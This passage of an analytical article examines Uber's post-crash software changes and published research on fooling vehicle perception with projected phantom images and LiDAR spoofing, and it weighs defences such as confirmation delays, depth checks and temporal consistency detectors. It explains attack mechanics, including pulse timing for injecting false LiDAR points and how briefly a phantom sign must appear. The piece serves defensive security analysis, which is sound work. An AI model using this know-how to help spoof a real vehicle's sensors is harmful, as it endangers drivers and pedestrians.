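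The regulatory gap remains, although Uber's programme has ended. NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations* notes that another developer has since acquired the Uber division. It gives no closing date for the recommendations that NHTSA require companies to submit safety reports before testing automated cars, and that the agency evaluate those reports.

### What Uber changed

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed in December 2018 with different software. The new version keeps an object's earlier positions when its label changes and uses them in every forecast. It also treats crossing the road away from a crosswalk as a possible goal for a pedestrian.

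Uber shortened the action suppression delay, then removed it. The car now brakes in an emergency even when braking can only reduce the force of the impact. The jerk limit rose from 5 to 20 m/s³, so the brakes can reach 7 m/s² in 0.35 seconds instead of 1.4. Volvo's emergency braking stays on, because Uber moved its own radars to another frequency and worked with Volvo to decide which system takes priority. Each car again carries two people, and a camera-based system sounds a chime if the person in the driver's seat looks away for several seconds.

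To see whether the changes would have mattered in Tempe, Uber ran the crash's sensor data through its September 2018 software. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber reported that the software correctly classified Herzberg as a pedestrian 88 metres away, 4.5 seconds before the original impact. It then predicted that she would cross and started controlled braking more than four seconds before the impact, which would have prevented the crash.

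This result comes from Uber's own simulation of a crash its engineers already knew in detail. The new software also included changes beyond those described to investigators, some of them planned before the crash, so the simulation can't show which change made the difference. It provides little evidence about the value of keeping the tracking history, because the new software labelled the pedestrian correctly early on and didn't have to forecast her path while the label kept changing. A more informative test would force the original sequence of wrong labels on the new software and compare its forecasts with and without her earlier positions.

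Uber also told investigators that removing the hold had not led to more false alarms or more hard braking for nonexistent hazards. That is encouraging, because false alarms were the reason for the hold, but the evidence came from a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh driven at no more than 25 mph. At that speed, a car braking at 7 m/s² stops in about 9 metres once the brakes are fully on, compared with 29 metres at the 45 mph Uber had allowed in Tempe. A false object 20 metres ahead would therefore trigger an emergency only at the higher speed. A short loop also has much less variety in its reflections, shadows and parked vehicles than a city, so the Pittsburgh tests can't show how often the new software would brake unnecessarily on a road like the one where Herzberg died.

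## Phantom images shown for a fraction of a second

Uber's engineers worried about false alarms that arise by accident, but an attacker can also cause false alarms on purpose and choose how long each one lasts. In *Phantom of the ADAS*, Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues (2020) tested how briefly an image could appear and still fool two commercial driver assistance systems, a Tesla Model X and a Mobileye 630. Both systems are now old, so the results are not a guide to cars on sale today. They are still valuable because the researchers tested finished products on real roads and measured how detection depends on duration.

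### Why an attacker would keep it brief

The researchers, most of them at Ben-Gurion University in Israel, used ordinary pictures of people and road signs. Many earlier attacks required an image altered to exploit a particular detector, or a sticker placed on a real sign. This attack requires no knowledge of the detector, only a projector, which a drone could carry, or control of a digital billboard. Neither method leaves physical evidence at the scene.

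The attacker keeps the image short because a human driver could notice a lasting phantom and override the car. Half a second is still long enough for a person to see it, since younger drivers in the MIT experiment needed only 220 milliseconds to detect a hazard. But those drivers were looking for hazards, while a driver passing a billboard has little reason to study the corner of an advertisement.

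An attacker targeting a driverless car has no such reason to keep a phantom brief, since one that stays visible for several seconds will pass any practical confirmation rule. Split-second phantoms are therefore mainly a threat to driver assistance systems.

### What the two systems did

In the pedestrian test, the researchers projected a picture of a person onto a closed road and drove the Tesla towards it with cruise control set at 18 mph. The car showed a pedestrian on its display and braked to 14 mph, even though its forward radar and ultrasonic sensors could not have detected a solid body there.

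Press accounts made this result sound stronger than it was. A Wired article, reposted as Ben-Gurion University's *Split-Second ‘Phantom’ Images Can Fool Tesla’s Autopilot*, says the Tesla stopped for a pedestrian who appeared for a fraction of a second. The researchers report that the car slowed by 4 mph in the 18 mph test, give no duration for the image, and present the test as an ordinary phantom attack rather than a split-second one. The test is good evidence that the car would brake for a flat picture, but not that it would brake for one shown only briefly.

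For the billboard test, the researchers put a 42-inch television in the middle of a campus road to stand in for a billboard, and played a McDonald's advertisement with a stop sign added in the upper left corner for half a second. A Tesla with the newer HW3 computer approached on Autopilot, identified the sign and stopped in the road. The researchers reported this as a demonstration and gave no success rate. A real billboard stands beside the road, so the car would see it from a different angle and have more reason to ignore it.

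The Mobileye 630 PRO is a camera and small display that owners add to a car. It warns the driver but can't brake or steer, so the worst it can do is give a false warning. In separate tests for *Spoofing Mobileye 630’s Video Camera Using a Projector*, Nassi, Nassi and colleagues fitted one to a Renault Captur and drove the car at about 25 km/h towards signs projected on a screen. They also used a drone to project a speed limit in a city street where the real limit was 30 km/h, and the display showed 90 km/h.

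Some of the Mobileye's errors didn't depend on how long the sign was shown. It accepted a speed limit sign in the wrong colours, even in black and white, but rejected all seven wrong shapes. When the sign showed 88 km/h, a limit that doesn't exist, the Mobileye displayed 80. Software that checked the colour or the number could have rejected these signs in a single frame, though a colour check might also reject real signs that are faded or lit by yellow street lights.

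### How long a sign had to last

To measure the effect of duration, the researchers placed a white screen 2 metres in front of the Tesla and projected a stop sign onto it at 24 frames a second. In the first of 24 videos, the sign appeared for one frame (about 41 milliseconds) of every second. Each later video added one frame, so in the last the sign appeared for the full second. Because a phantom could appear at any moment in practice, they also made the sign appear one frame later each second.

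The Tesla detected every sign shown for more than 416 milliseconds, or about ten frames. The conditions were easy because the car didn't have to detect a small sign at a distance or while moving.

The number of appearances falls as the duration rises, from 24 for the one-frame sign to one for the 24-frame sign. If the researchers played each video once, signs lasting 11 frames or more appeared 105 times in total. If those appearances were independent, detecting all 105 would mean, with 95% confidence, that the true detection rate was above about 97%. They were not entirely independent. In the 23-frame video, the sign disappeared for only two frames before it returned, so a tracker that keeps following an object through short gaps would have treated both appearances as one sign.

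A confirmation rule would make detection reliable only after several frames. But the researchers tested the car without seeing its software, and a car with no confirmation rule could give a similar result, because a detector that finds the sign in only some frames gets more chances when the sign is displayed longer. The table compares two invented designs, on the assumption that detections in different frames are independent and that the camera captures one frame for each projected frame.

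| Frames shown | One detection is enough; detector finds the sign in 40% of frames | Three in a row are needed; detector finds the sign in 90% of frames |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 0% |
| 2 | 64% | 0% |
| 3 | 78% | 73% |
| 5 | 92% | 87% |
| 10 | 99.4% | 99.5% |

The designs give practically identical results at ten frames, so the 416-millisecond figure alone isn't enough to tell which kind of software the Tesla had. They differ clearly only at one and two frames, where a strict rule lets no signs through and a weak detector without a rule lets through many.

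The Mobileye shows a little more evidence of a cut-off. Nassi and colleagues could fool it with an image lasting 100 milliseconds, but not with anything shorter. They suggest the camera's frame rate was probably responsible. But a slow camera should still catch some shorter images by chance, so if none of them worked, a requirement for more than one frame explains the result at least as well. Nassi and colleagues describe only "a few experiments" on this point, so chance could also explain the failures.

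### Did 125 milliseconds fool the Tesla?

The best-known duration from this research, 125 milliseconds, is probably attributed to the wrong system. On their project page, also called *Phantom of the ADAS*, Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues say that a stop sign shown for 125 milliseconds in a billboard advertisement made the Tesla stop. But *Demo* (2021), their short paper on the same test, gives the duration as 500 milliseconds.

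The reports based on interviews and talks agree with the longer figure. The Wired article gives 0.42 seconds for the Tesla and an eighth of a second (125 milliseconds) for the Mobileye. *Tesla and Mobileye autopilots duped by “phantoms”* (Moiseev, 2021), a post on the security company Kaspersky's blog about the researchers' conference talk, gives 400 and 125 milliseconds. The most likely explanation is that the project page mistakenly gives the Mobileye's figure for the Tesla. A 125-millisecond sign might still have fooled the Tesla occasionally, because 416 milliseconds is only the duration above which detection never failed.

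Even the 500-millisecond figure may not be exact. Nassi and colleagues say the sign filled nine consecutive frames of the advertisement, which would last 500 milliseconds only at 18 frames a second, an unusual rate for video. At 24 frames a second, they would last 375 milliseconds, slightly less than the duration at which the Tesla became reliable in the other test.

### Waiting longer for signs than for people

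The obvious defence is to make the car wait longer than the phantom lasts. To reject the billboard sign, the Tesla would have needed to see a sign for more than half a second before it responded. At a steady speed, a car covers these distances while it waits:

| Speed | 416 ms | 500 ms | 1 second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 3.5 m | 4.2 m | 8.3 m |
| 50 km/h | 5.8 m | 6.9 m | 13.9 m |
| 108 km/h | 12.5 m | 15 m | 30 m |

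Moiseev calculates that a 400-millisecond delay adds almost 7 metres to the stopping distance at 60 km/h, and suggests that developers found a few extra feet acceptable because braking takes dozens of feet anyway. That is reasonable for an object far ahead, but not for a pedestrian who steps out 15 metres in front of a car travelling at 48 km/h, because waiting half a second raises the impact speed from 10 to about 36 km/h.

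A stop sign usually gives the car much more time. If the car reads the sign from 60 metres away at the same speed and brakes gently at 3 m/s², it needs about 33 metres to stop, including 0.2 seconds of latency. It could therefore wait two seconds and still stop at the sign. Ignoring a stop sign altogether can be fatal, but confirming it half a second late seldom matters. A speed limit sign is even less urgent, since a second's delay normally means only one more second at the old speed.

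A single confirmation time for every class of object is therefore a poor design. A one-second rule for fixed signs would have blocked the billboard attack with almost no downside, but the same rule for pedestrians would cause serious injuries. Some signs also need a quicker response, such as one that a road worker turns to "stop" as the car approaches, or one hidden behind a lorry until the last moment. The car could shorten the wait when it is already close to the sign.

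The longer wait wouldn't stop an attacker who shows the sign for two seconds, but it would make the attack easier for a driver to notice, which is some protection in an ADAS.

Pedestrians need a different kind of protection, because the car can't safely wait for more frames before reacting to them. Charlie Miller, then the lead vehicle security architect at Cruise, told Wired that LiDAR "would not have been susceptible to this type of attack", because it measures distance and doesn't respond to the picture on a billboard. This argument is strong in the case of a projected pedestrian. A person standing on the road reflects laser pulses from head to foot, while a projection leaves only the road surface to reflect them, and LiDAR can measure the difference in a single sweep.

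The argument is weaker for signs, because a real stop sign and a billboard are both flat panels with pictures on them. LiDAR would detect a solid surface in the right place, and the car would have to notice that the surface is too large or has the wrong outline. The researchers didn't test any car with LiDAR, and attackers can also inject false LiDAR returns. But the two defences complement each other against projected images. Waiting works best for signs, which are hard to verify by depth, while depth checks work best for pedestrians, since a delayed reaction to a real pedestrian is the most dangerous.

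Requiring depth confirmation can also make a car ignore real objects. Nassi and colleagues guess that Tesla, which didn't explain its design, followed a "better safe than sorry" policy, under which the camera alone could trigger braking even if the radar detected nothing. Ben Nassi told Wired that a car which ignored every object its other sensors failed to confirm would "probably have some accidents". Radar can easily miss a pedestrian, so the lack of a radar detection is weak evidence that nobody is there. It is much stronger evidence when a LiDAR sweep with a clear view of the road 15 metres ahead detects nothing. The weight given to one sensor over another should therefore depend on which of them would have been likely to detect a real object.

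Tesla told the researchers that Autopilot is only for attentive drivers with their hands on the wheel. Yisroel Mirsky, one of the researchers, answered that many people don't use it that way. Attention can fade, as the Tempe operator's did, and even an attentive driver can only cancel false braking after it has begun. The researchers' remedy is an image check called GhostBusters, which tests whether a sign looks real, regardless of how long it appears.

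### Tests on newer systems

Newer experiments still fool cars with false objects, but these objects stay in place. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) describes projecting false lane markings or obstacles throughout an eight-second attack. At 24 frames a second, that is 192 frames, so the experiment doesn't help determine how few frames would be enough to fool a car.

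*T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) tested sign recognition in two production vehicles from leading brands. The researchers placed false signs, either a 5 km/h speed limit or a "Children Crossing" warning, directly ahead of the vehicle or off to the side. They drove past ten times in each scenario, on a sunny afternoon, with the signs visible for the whole approach. They counted a run as a success if the vehicle displayed the false sign, and reported a 97% success rate overall. They did not measure whether the vehicle slowed down.

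Neither experiment updates the 416-millisecond figure, which applies to the hardware and software of one Tesla in 2020. Tesla has since dropped radar and changed its software many times, so its current cars could be easier or harder to fool with a brief image.

### Signs that the car remembers

In the 2025 test, the researchers moved the vehicle away from the site after every run and made sure that its memory had cleared. They did this because many commercial systems use spatial memorization, which means the software stores a recognised sign with its location and doesn't need to detect it again in every frame. Drivers need this kind of memory because a speed limit still applies long after the sign is out of view.

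A brief phantom image can cause a longer error if the software stores what it detects. If it stores a false 90 km/h sign after half a second, the display can keep showing 90 after the projector is off. The duration of the image then affects only whether the sign is stored, not how long the error lasts. A driver who looks at the display a few seconds later sees the wrong limit and no evidence of an attack.

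The same memory makes a brief disappearance harmless. If a passing lorry or an attacker hides a real sign for half a second after the car has recognised it, the car still has the record. To make the car miss the sign, an attacker has to keep it from being recognised throughout the approach.

This may help explain why attacks that work well in the laboratory often do badly on real cars. Security researchers who tested published sign attacks on commercial systems at large scale found that some always worked against a particular function, but overall success rates were much lower than expected. They identified spatial memorization as one potential major factor.

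Suppose a sign is in view for 50 frames, detection in each frame is independent, and the software stores the sign the first time it detects it. An attack that hides a real sign in 90% of frames has a 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, chance of hiding it in all 50. An attack that makes a false sign appear in only 10% of frames succeeds about 99.5% of the time, because a single detection is enough.

Both results reverse if a confirmation rule lets the software store a sign in memory only after three detections in a row. The false sign is then stored about 4% of the time instead of 99.5%, but the attack that hides a real sign succeeds about 96% of the time instead of 0.5%. The rule can't reduce one error without increasing the other, because the detector reports a sign in 10% of frames in both cases.

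The software could do better by also checking whether a stored sign is still there. A real stop sign normally stays visible until the car reaches it, but a sign in an advertisement disappears while the car still has a clear view of the billboard. If the camera detects no sign there for a second, the software has good reason to delete the record, unless something such as a lorry is blocking the view. A speed limit is harder to correct once the car has passed the place where the sign appeared, because the camera can no longer see it. The software would have to compare the limit with a map or wait for the next sign.

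## LiDAR phantoms that last for seconds

An image of a pedestrian projected onto the road is flat, so a single LiDAR sweep can show that nobody is standing there. An attacker can get around this check by sending false returns to the LiDAR itself, which creates a phantom with depth. The phantom can last as long as the attacker keeps sending them, so a confirmation rule that would reject a half-second image may not stop it.

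### How false returns create an object

*Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2019) explains that a spoofing attack uses the same channel as the LiDAR's own measurements. The attacker aims a second laser at the sensor, which registers the false pulse as an echo. The attacker doesn't have to touch the car or its computers.

The false pulse's arrival time sets the distance of the false point. A pulse that arrives 10 nanoseconds later puts the point 1.5 metres further away, because the LiDAR halves the delay to allow for the trip out and back. The point appears in the direction the LiDAR is scanning at that moment, so an attacker who knows the scan pattern can add points one by one until they form the shape of a car.

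The simplest attack records the LiDAR's pulse and sends it back, but this can only create points further away than the attacker. To create a closer point, the attacker has to send the false pulse earlier. If the attacker stands 50 metres ahead and wants a phantom at 20 metres, the false pulse must arrive 133 nanoseconds after the LiDAR fires. The pulse takes 167 nanoseconds to reach the car, so the attacker has to fire about 33 nanoseconds before the LiDAR does, which is possible only if the LiDAR's timing is predictable. *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2020) describes earlier attacks that placed points very close to the victim's car.

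The detector receives the false points mixed in with the real ones, and it may report a car if they look enough like one.

### From 60 points to a wall across the road

Early attacks needed few fake LiDAR points because the detectors were easy to fool. In 2019, about 60 points were enough to make Apollo 2.5 report a vehicle close ahead, although a real one should return around 2,000. The attack published in 2020 used 140 points, according to *ATLAS* (Zhang, Panse and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for testing detectors against such attacks.

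Since then, attackers have learned to inject many more fake points and, more recently, to aim at a fast-moving car. The speeds and ranges of the two older attacks in the table come from a survey by Sato, Suzuki and colleagues in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, presented in 2025.

| Attack | False points | Fastest test on a moving target | Longest range | Did driving software brake for the phantom? |
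|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* | 140 | None | 5 m | Not tested on a vehicle |
| *PLA-LiDAR* (2023) | Up to 4,200 | Attacker driving alongside, with no difference in speed | 15 m | Not tested on a vehicle |
| Jin, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *PhantomLiDAR* | Over 16,000 | Under 10 km/h, for removal only | About 4 m when moving | Not tested on a vehicle |
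| Sato and colleagues | About 1,000 at 20 to 30 m | 60 km/h | 110 m | Yes, at 15 km/h |

The device in *PLA-LiDAR* measures the victim's scanning cycle and times its own pulses to match. One of its attacks replays the recorded points of a real object. The researchers tested the device on two commercial LiDARs and three detectors, and Zhang and colleagues report a false detection rate of 51% to 98% on two older detectors. That rate doesn't show how long an unbroken run of detections lasted.

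Jin and colleagues used radio waves instead of a laser. The waves induce a false signal directly in the LiDAR's receiving circuit, so the attacker barely has to aim. They created a ring of more than 16,000 points around the sensor and, in another test, a cluster shaped like a pedestrian. They measured how many points they could inject and how well they could control the shape, but not how long a detector or tracker would accept the false points. Their moving-car tests only tried to hide real objects. They hid the attacker's car in 87.2% of 500 frames when it drove close to the victim, and in 83.5% of 200 frames when it waited at the roadside while the victim turned.

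Sato and colleagues aimed a laser from the roadside at the LiDAR of a car travelling at 60 km/h. An infrared camera detected the LiDAR's light from over 100 metres away, and a motor kept the laser pointed at it. They injected a false wall into the LiDAR's data at a fixed place on the road and counted the false points as the car approached.

| Distance to the wall | Average number of false points |
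|---|---|
| 50–60 m | 248 |
| 40–50 m | 623 |
| 30–40 m | 897 |
| 20–30 m | 1,016 |
| 10–20 m | 676 |
| 0–10 m | 410 |

At 60 km/h, the car covers those 60 metres in 3.6 seconds, or 36 sweeps at ten per second. With the brakes and latency used earlier, it needs about 23 metres to stop. It could wait 2.2 seconds after the wall first appeared before braking, which is far longer than any ordinary confirmation rule requires. The phantom would be at its densest when the car had to decide whether to brake.

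But these averages don't show that the wall was there in every sweep. The car crosses each 10-metre band in about six sweeps, so an average of 1,016 points could come from six sweeps with about 1,000 points each, or from three with about 2,000 and three with none. Sato and colleagues didn't report whether a detector found the wall in each sweep.

Judging by the reported angles, the wall also shrank as the car approached, from about 6 metres wide at a distance of 35 metres to less than half a metre wide at 5 metres. A real wall would stay the same width, so a check on the object's size over time could reject this phantom even though a frame count would accept it.

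Sato and colleagues ran the braking test at a lower speed, 15 km/h. They injected a phantom wall in front of a small self-driving vehicle running Autoware.ai, an older generation of Autoware. The vehicle stopped before the wall and stayed there during the attack, so the phantom satisfied whatever confirmation rule the software had. But the detector grouped nearby points without having to recognise a shape, so the result may not apply to software that requires a recognisable car or person. The attacker's aim also has to change much more slowly at 15 km/h than at 60.

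### ATLAS: the same phantom for 32 frames

Zhang and colleagues simulated the attacks because physical experiments are too slow and expensive to repeat across hundreds of drives and many detectors. They used 195 recorded drives of about 20 seconds each from the Waymo Open Dataset. They alternated 32 normal frames with 32 attacked ones, so each phantom lasted 3.2 seconds. They chose this length because real devices can sustain attacks for several seconds and the detectors they tested use up to 32 frames of history.

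To make a phantom, the researchers copied the laser points of a real vehicle from elsewhere in the dataset. They adjusted the copy to sit on the ground, then removed false points that would lie behind real objects and real points that the phantom would block. The easiest attacks used 100 to 200 points, and the hardest used 500 to 1,000.

In one version, the phantom kept the same position relative to the car, as if the attacker were driving alongside. In the other, it stayed at a fixed place on the road, like a parked car. The software placed this fixed phantom so that it would be 15 to 20 metres ahead in the last attacked frame. If the car travelled at a steady 50 km/h, the phantom would first appear about 60 metres ahead.

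An injection counted as successful if the detector output a box whose overlap with the phantom's box was at least 0.7, where overlap is the volume the two boxes share divided by the total volume they cover. For removal attacks, Zhang and colleagues deleted 90% to 100% of the points in a sector around a real vehicle. A removal counted as successful if no predicted box had an overlap of at least 0.7 with the vehicle's box.

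The table gives attack success rates for the hardest phantom at a fixed place and for the widest removal attack, which covered 60 degrees. Lower rates are better for the car.

| Detector | Frames used | Injection | Removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| CenterPoint | 1 | 0.32 | 0.77 |
| PHiM | 1 | 0.33 | 0.74 |
| CenterFormer | 1 | 0.34 | 0.73 |
| DSVT | 1 | 0.37 | 0.71 |
| LoGoNet, with cameras | 1 | 0.37 | 0.68 |
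| CenterPoint | 4 | 0.45 | 0.59 |
| MSF | 4 | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| MSF | 8 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| PTT | 32 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The detectors that used more frames missed fewer real vehicles but reported more phantoms. Zhang and colleagues found that, across the nine detectors, those that ranked higher on one kind of attack generally ranked lower on the other. This is weaker evidence than nine independent results would be, because MSF and PTT both refine initial detections from the four-frame CenterPoint. The cleanest comparisons are between versions of the same design. Going from one frame to four raised CenterPoint's injection rate from 0.32 to 0.45, and going from four to eight raised MSF's from 0.46 to 0.54. PTT uses 32 frames and did slightly better than the eight-frame MSF, so the number of frames isn't the only factor.

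Cameras didn't help much either. LoGoNet combines images with LiDAR points, and the phantom didn't appear in the images, yet LoGoNet was fooled slightly more often than single-frame CenterPoint. It uses the images to enrich the LiDAR data, not to check whether the two sensors agree.

Older frames helped against removal attacks only when the attack left some points in place. The 60-degree attack deleted 90% of the points, so a detector that merged four sweeps still had some points from the vehicle. The 20-degree attack deleted every point in the sector, and its success rate was between 0.94 and 1.00 against all nine detectors.

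The 0.7 overlap standard makes the injection rates understate the danger to a driver. If a detector places the box for a phantom car 1.8 metres wide 35 centimetres too far to one side, the overlap is 0.67 and the attack counts as a failure, though a real car would probably still brake. On the other hand, the measure counts boxes with low confidence scores, which driving software might discard. For most detectors and settings, at least a fifth of the phantom boxes had confidence scores above 0.7, so a higher confidence cut-off would remove many but not all of them.

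### Why more frames made the phantoms more convincing

One of two explanations Zhang and colleagues consider is that detectors rely too much on the current frame. Most multi-frame detectors use their memory of earlier frames only after proposing objects from the latest data, so they never check whether an object could plausibly have appeared there.

The removal tests fit this explanation. When a 40-degree attack began, the four-frame CenterPoint's failure rate rose from 0 to about 0.47 after one attacked frame, then to about 0.9 when all four were attacked. The rate fell to about 0.15 after one normal frame, although the other three were still corrupted. PTT's rate likewise fell from about 0.85 to 0.10 with 31 corrupted frames still in its history. The detectors evidently used earlier frames to refine what they detected in the current frame, but did not require an object to appear in those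 earlier frames.

The other explanation is that engineers often add training examples by copying objects from one recorded scene into another, sometimes in places where a real LiDAR couldn't have detected them. A detector trained this way learns to label a car-shaped cluster of points as a car even when it doesn't fit its surroundings. Injection attacks produce almost exactly this kind of cluster.

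To distinguish between the explanations, Zhang and colleagues built a memory module that works at the start of the process. It predicts which parts of the scene should be occupied, compares the prediction with the incoming data and filters out parts that seem doubtful. They trained PHiM, a detector that processes each sweep in slices, with and without the module on a twentieth of the Waymo data.

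The module helped a little against removal. In the 60-degree attack, it cut the success rate from 0.87 to 0.82. Against injection, it raised the attack's success rate in five of the six settings, and by 2.4 percentage points on average over all six. Zhang and colleagues take this as support for the training explanation, since a detector that examined the data earlier still accepted the phantoms.

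The experiment doesn't fully support that conclusion. The module makes its predictions from other slices of the same sweep, not from earlier sweeps, so the results don't show whether data from the previous second would expose a phantom. The module also made PHiM a better detector on normal data, and in these tests better detectors tended to accept more phantoms. A more direct test would be to train the same detector with and without pasted objects, then compare the two under attack.

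Another, simpler cause may be that the four-frame CenterPoint merges its sweeps. A phantom that stays at one place on the road therefore gains points just as a parked car does, and 500 false points per sweep become as many as 2,000 over four sweeps.

### What ATLAS doesn't measure

Zhang and colleagues tested detectors without a tracker or brakes, so their success rates, including the 0.54, don't show how many phantoms would pass a confirmation rule.

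At one extreme, the detector has a 54% chance of finding a phantom in each frame, independent of the other frames. A rule that requires three detections in a row would then confirm 96% of phantoms at some point during the 32 frames. The same rule would confirm 52% with single-frame CenterPoint, which has a 32% chance per frame.

At the other extreme, the detector finds the same 54% of the phantoms in every frame and never finds the rest. The rule would then confirm each of those phantoms on its third frame, and a rule that required 20 detections would still confirm them all. To find out which extreme is closer to the truth, researchers would need to publish the runs of detections for each phantom or put a tracker after the detector.

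The simulation also favors the attacker by putting the injected points in the right place, with the right spacing, in all 32 frames. Zhang and colleagues made their removal attacks, but not their injection attacks, fail at random in some frames, based on failure rates that Sato and colleagues measured. They say that tests with real attack hardware are still needed.

### What another frame is worth against an attacker

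With the earlier detection rates of 90% for a real object and 1% for a false one, each hit adds 4.5 to the track score. But if an attacker can make a phantom appear in 90% of frames, hits and misses are as likely for the phantom as for a real object, so neither helps tell them apart, no matter how many frames the car collects.

Waiting still rules out accidental errors. Suppose the chance of a pedestrian at a particular spot is 1 in 10,000, as before, and the chance of an attack there is 1 in a million. After three detections, the probability that the pedestrian is real is 97.7%. It is 99.0% after both ten and a hundred detections, because the remaining doubt comes entirely from the possibility of an attack. If an attack were as likely as a pedestrian, the probability would never rise above 50%.

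Each extra frame a car waits before confirming an object leaves it less distance to brake. Lengthening the confirmation rule to stop a steady phantom therefore delays the response to real people without stopping the phantom.

The rule can accept a phantom sooner than a real pedestrian. A phantom that appears in 98% of frames takes about three frames to be detected three times in a row, compared with 14 for the half-hidden pedestrian.

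Waiting has some value again if the phantom flickers. Suppose the phantom appears in a random half of the frames, while the detector finds a real object in 90% of them. A hit now adds only 0.6 to the tracker's score and a miss subtracts 1.6, so a miss is stronger evidence than a hit. With the limits used earlier, the tracker would need about nine frames on average to reject the phantom and 19 to confirm the real object, which is nearly two seconds, or 26 metres at 50 km/h. A rule that only looks for three hits in a row is worse, because it would accept this phantom after 1.4 seconds on average.

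### How steady the physical attacks are

Holding a phantom in place is harder when the car moves. *Navigating Threats* (2024), a survey of physical attacks on LiDAR, explains that the attacker must synchronise the false signal with the car's motion and sustain the illusion in real time. Sato and colleagues note that at 100 metres, small errors in the optics or motor can put the aim off by a few metres.

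Physical evidence suggests that a phantom can remain steadily visible to a slow or stationary car. The Autoware.ai vehicle stopped for the phantom wall and stayed stopped, which it would not have done if the wall had kept disappearing for long. In a separate test with nothing moving, Sato and colleagues hid a real car from Apollo's detector with a 98% success rate over 15 seconds. Although this attack removed an object instead of creating one, it shows that the equipment can keep working for far longer than a confirmation rule lasts.

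The evidence for a fast car is less complete. At 60 km/h, the wall had hundreds of points on average in every distance band, so it was probably detected in a long series of frames, but there may have been gaps because frame-by-frame results are missing. Some attacks at this speed lose frames. One of Sato and colleagues' removal methods fires only after its receiver picks up the LiDAR's laser, and the receiver sometimes missed the laser when the car was moving. At 60 km/h, that method succeeded every time when the car was at least 40 metres from the pedestrian, but only 50% of the time at 20 to 30 metres. The lower figure is hard to interpret because the detector found the pedestrian only 49% of the time at that distance even without an attack.

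In an injection attack, the attacker also needs to know the LiDAR's timing and could lose frames for the same reason. But sweeps come at regular intervals, so the attacker may be able to fix this by firing at the predicted moment whenever the receiver misses the laser, as Sato and colleagues suggest.

A confirmation rule would be ineffective even if a phantom were missing from a few frames. If injection on a moving car were as reliable as Jin and colleagues' removal attack, which worked in 87.2% of frames, and failures were independent, a phantom would take four frames on average to be detected in three consecutive frames. A real object that the detector finds in 90% of frames would take 3.7.

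Lost frames matter more in a removal attack than in an injection attack. *SoK* (2025), a survey of sensor attacks, lists high continuity among the conditions for a LiDAR removal attack to end in a collision, because the car gets another chance to detect the object whenever the attack lapses. Injection may need much less continuity, since Sato and colleagues point out that a phantom could cause hard braking even if it lasts only a few frames. A confirmation rule can prevent that braking, so the attacker still has to build equipment that can hold a phantom for longer.

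Attackers can also vary false points over time. In *D-SLAMSpoof*, Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2026) coordinated injected points from sweep to sweep to mislead a vehicle about its own position. They weren't trying to create a phantom pedestrian or car, but a similar method might make one move more realistically.

The main limit on these injection results is that they come from older sensors. Sato and colleagues injected their wall into a LiDAR with a predictable scan pattern. Many newer models randomise the timing of their pulses. This was originally meant to avoid interference from other LiDARs, but it also makes the synchronisation needed for the attack virtually impossible. Random timing can block the phantom in the first frame without delaying the response to a real pedestrian.

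## Checks on how an object behaves over time

Random laser timing protects only newer LiDARs. With older LiDARs and cameras, the software has to detect phantoms from the data. Even a phantom steady enough to pass a frame count may behave unlike a real object. The false wall that Sato and colleagues injected shrank and lost points as the car approached. A real object that stays fully in view returns about 25 times as many laser points at 5 metres as at 25 metres, but the wall returned fewer than half as many at 5 metres as at 25. A tracker that recorded each object's point count could have rejected the wall.

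### Comparing an object with the last second

*Temporal Consistency Checks to Detect LiDAR Spoofing Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (You, Hau and Demetriou, 2021) introduced a check called 3D-TC2, which runs two neural networks in parallel. An ordinary detector finds objects in the latest LiDAR sweep. The other network, MotionNet, receives only the previous 20 sweeps, about a second of data, and forecasts whether each cell of an overhead grid should now contain a vehicle, a bicycle, a pedestrian, something else or background. The software then lays each detected box over the grid and raises an alarm if the most common class in the cells underneath differs from the box's label. A phantom car that has just appeared should raise the alarm, because the forecast should show only background under its box.

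To test this, You and colleagues took 362 sweeps from nuScenes and added one false object to each, 5 to 8 metres ahead of the car. The check caught 98% of the phantom cars that fooled the detector, but only 57% or 47% of the phantom pedestrians, depending on the detector. For phantom cyclists the figures were 95% and 46%. But the check would probably flag most real cyclists as well, because MotionNet gave the "bicycle" class to less than 3% of the cells inside the boxes of real, nearby cyclists.

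The reported running time is 24 milliseconds, of which MotionNet takes 19 and the comparison 5. The 19-millisecond figure comes from the MotionNet paper rather than a new measurement. The total assumes the faster of the two detectors. With the slower one, which needs 50 milliseconds, it would be about 55.

Boxes fit small objects badly, which is one reason for the poor results with pedestrians. *ADoPT* (Cho, Cao and colleagues, 2023) therefore uses the raw laser points. Its software estimates how each point moved between sweeps, on the assumption that neighbouring points move together, and uses these estimates to move the points from the last ten sweeps to their expected current positions. It merges these old points with the new sweep, groups nearby points into clusters, and discards every cluster that contains an old point. The remaining clusters contain only points from the new sweep. If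 there are enough of these points, the software raises an alarm.

On the attack data from the 3D-TC2 study, ADoPT detected 97% of phantom cars, 98% of cyclists and 95% of pedestrians, with false alarms in 4.5% of clean frames. Against sparser phantom cars, with at most 64 points, it detected 85% and raised false alarms in 9.3%. Cho and colleagues measured 3D-TC2's false alarm rate at 16% to 21% of clean frames, or about two false alarms per second at ten frames a second. At that frame rate, ADoPT's 4.5% rate would still average one false alarm every 2.2 seconds.

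Even these figures may be optimistic. Cho and colleagues used different pairs of cluster settings for the dense and sparse attacks, choosing the pair that worked best against each, but nobody can know in advance which attack a car will face. The dense test also used only ten 20-second scenes, a little over three minutes of driving.

ADoPT's main practical problem is that it is slow. It takes 2.1 seconds to process a sweep on a desktop graphics card, and a car at 50 km/h covers 29 metres in that time. A faster version takes 0.7 seconds but keeps only about 87% of the accuracy. Almost all of the delay is computation. The method doesn't need a long history, since detection was nearly as good with two past sweeps as with fifteen.

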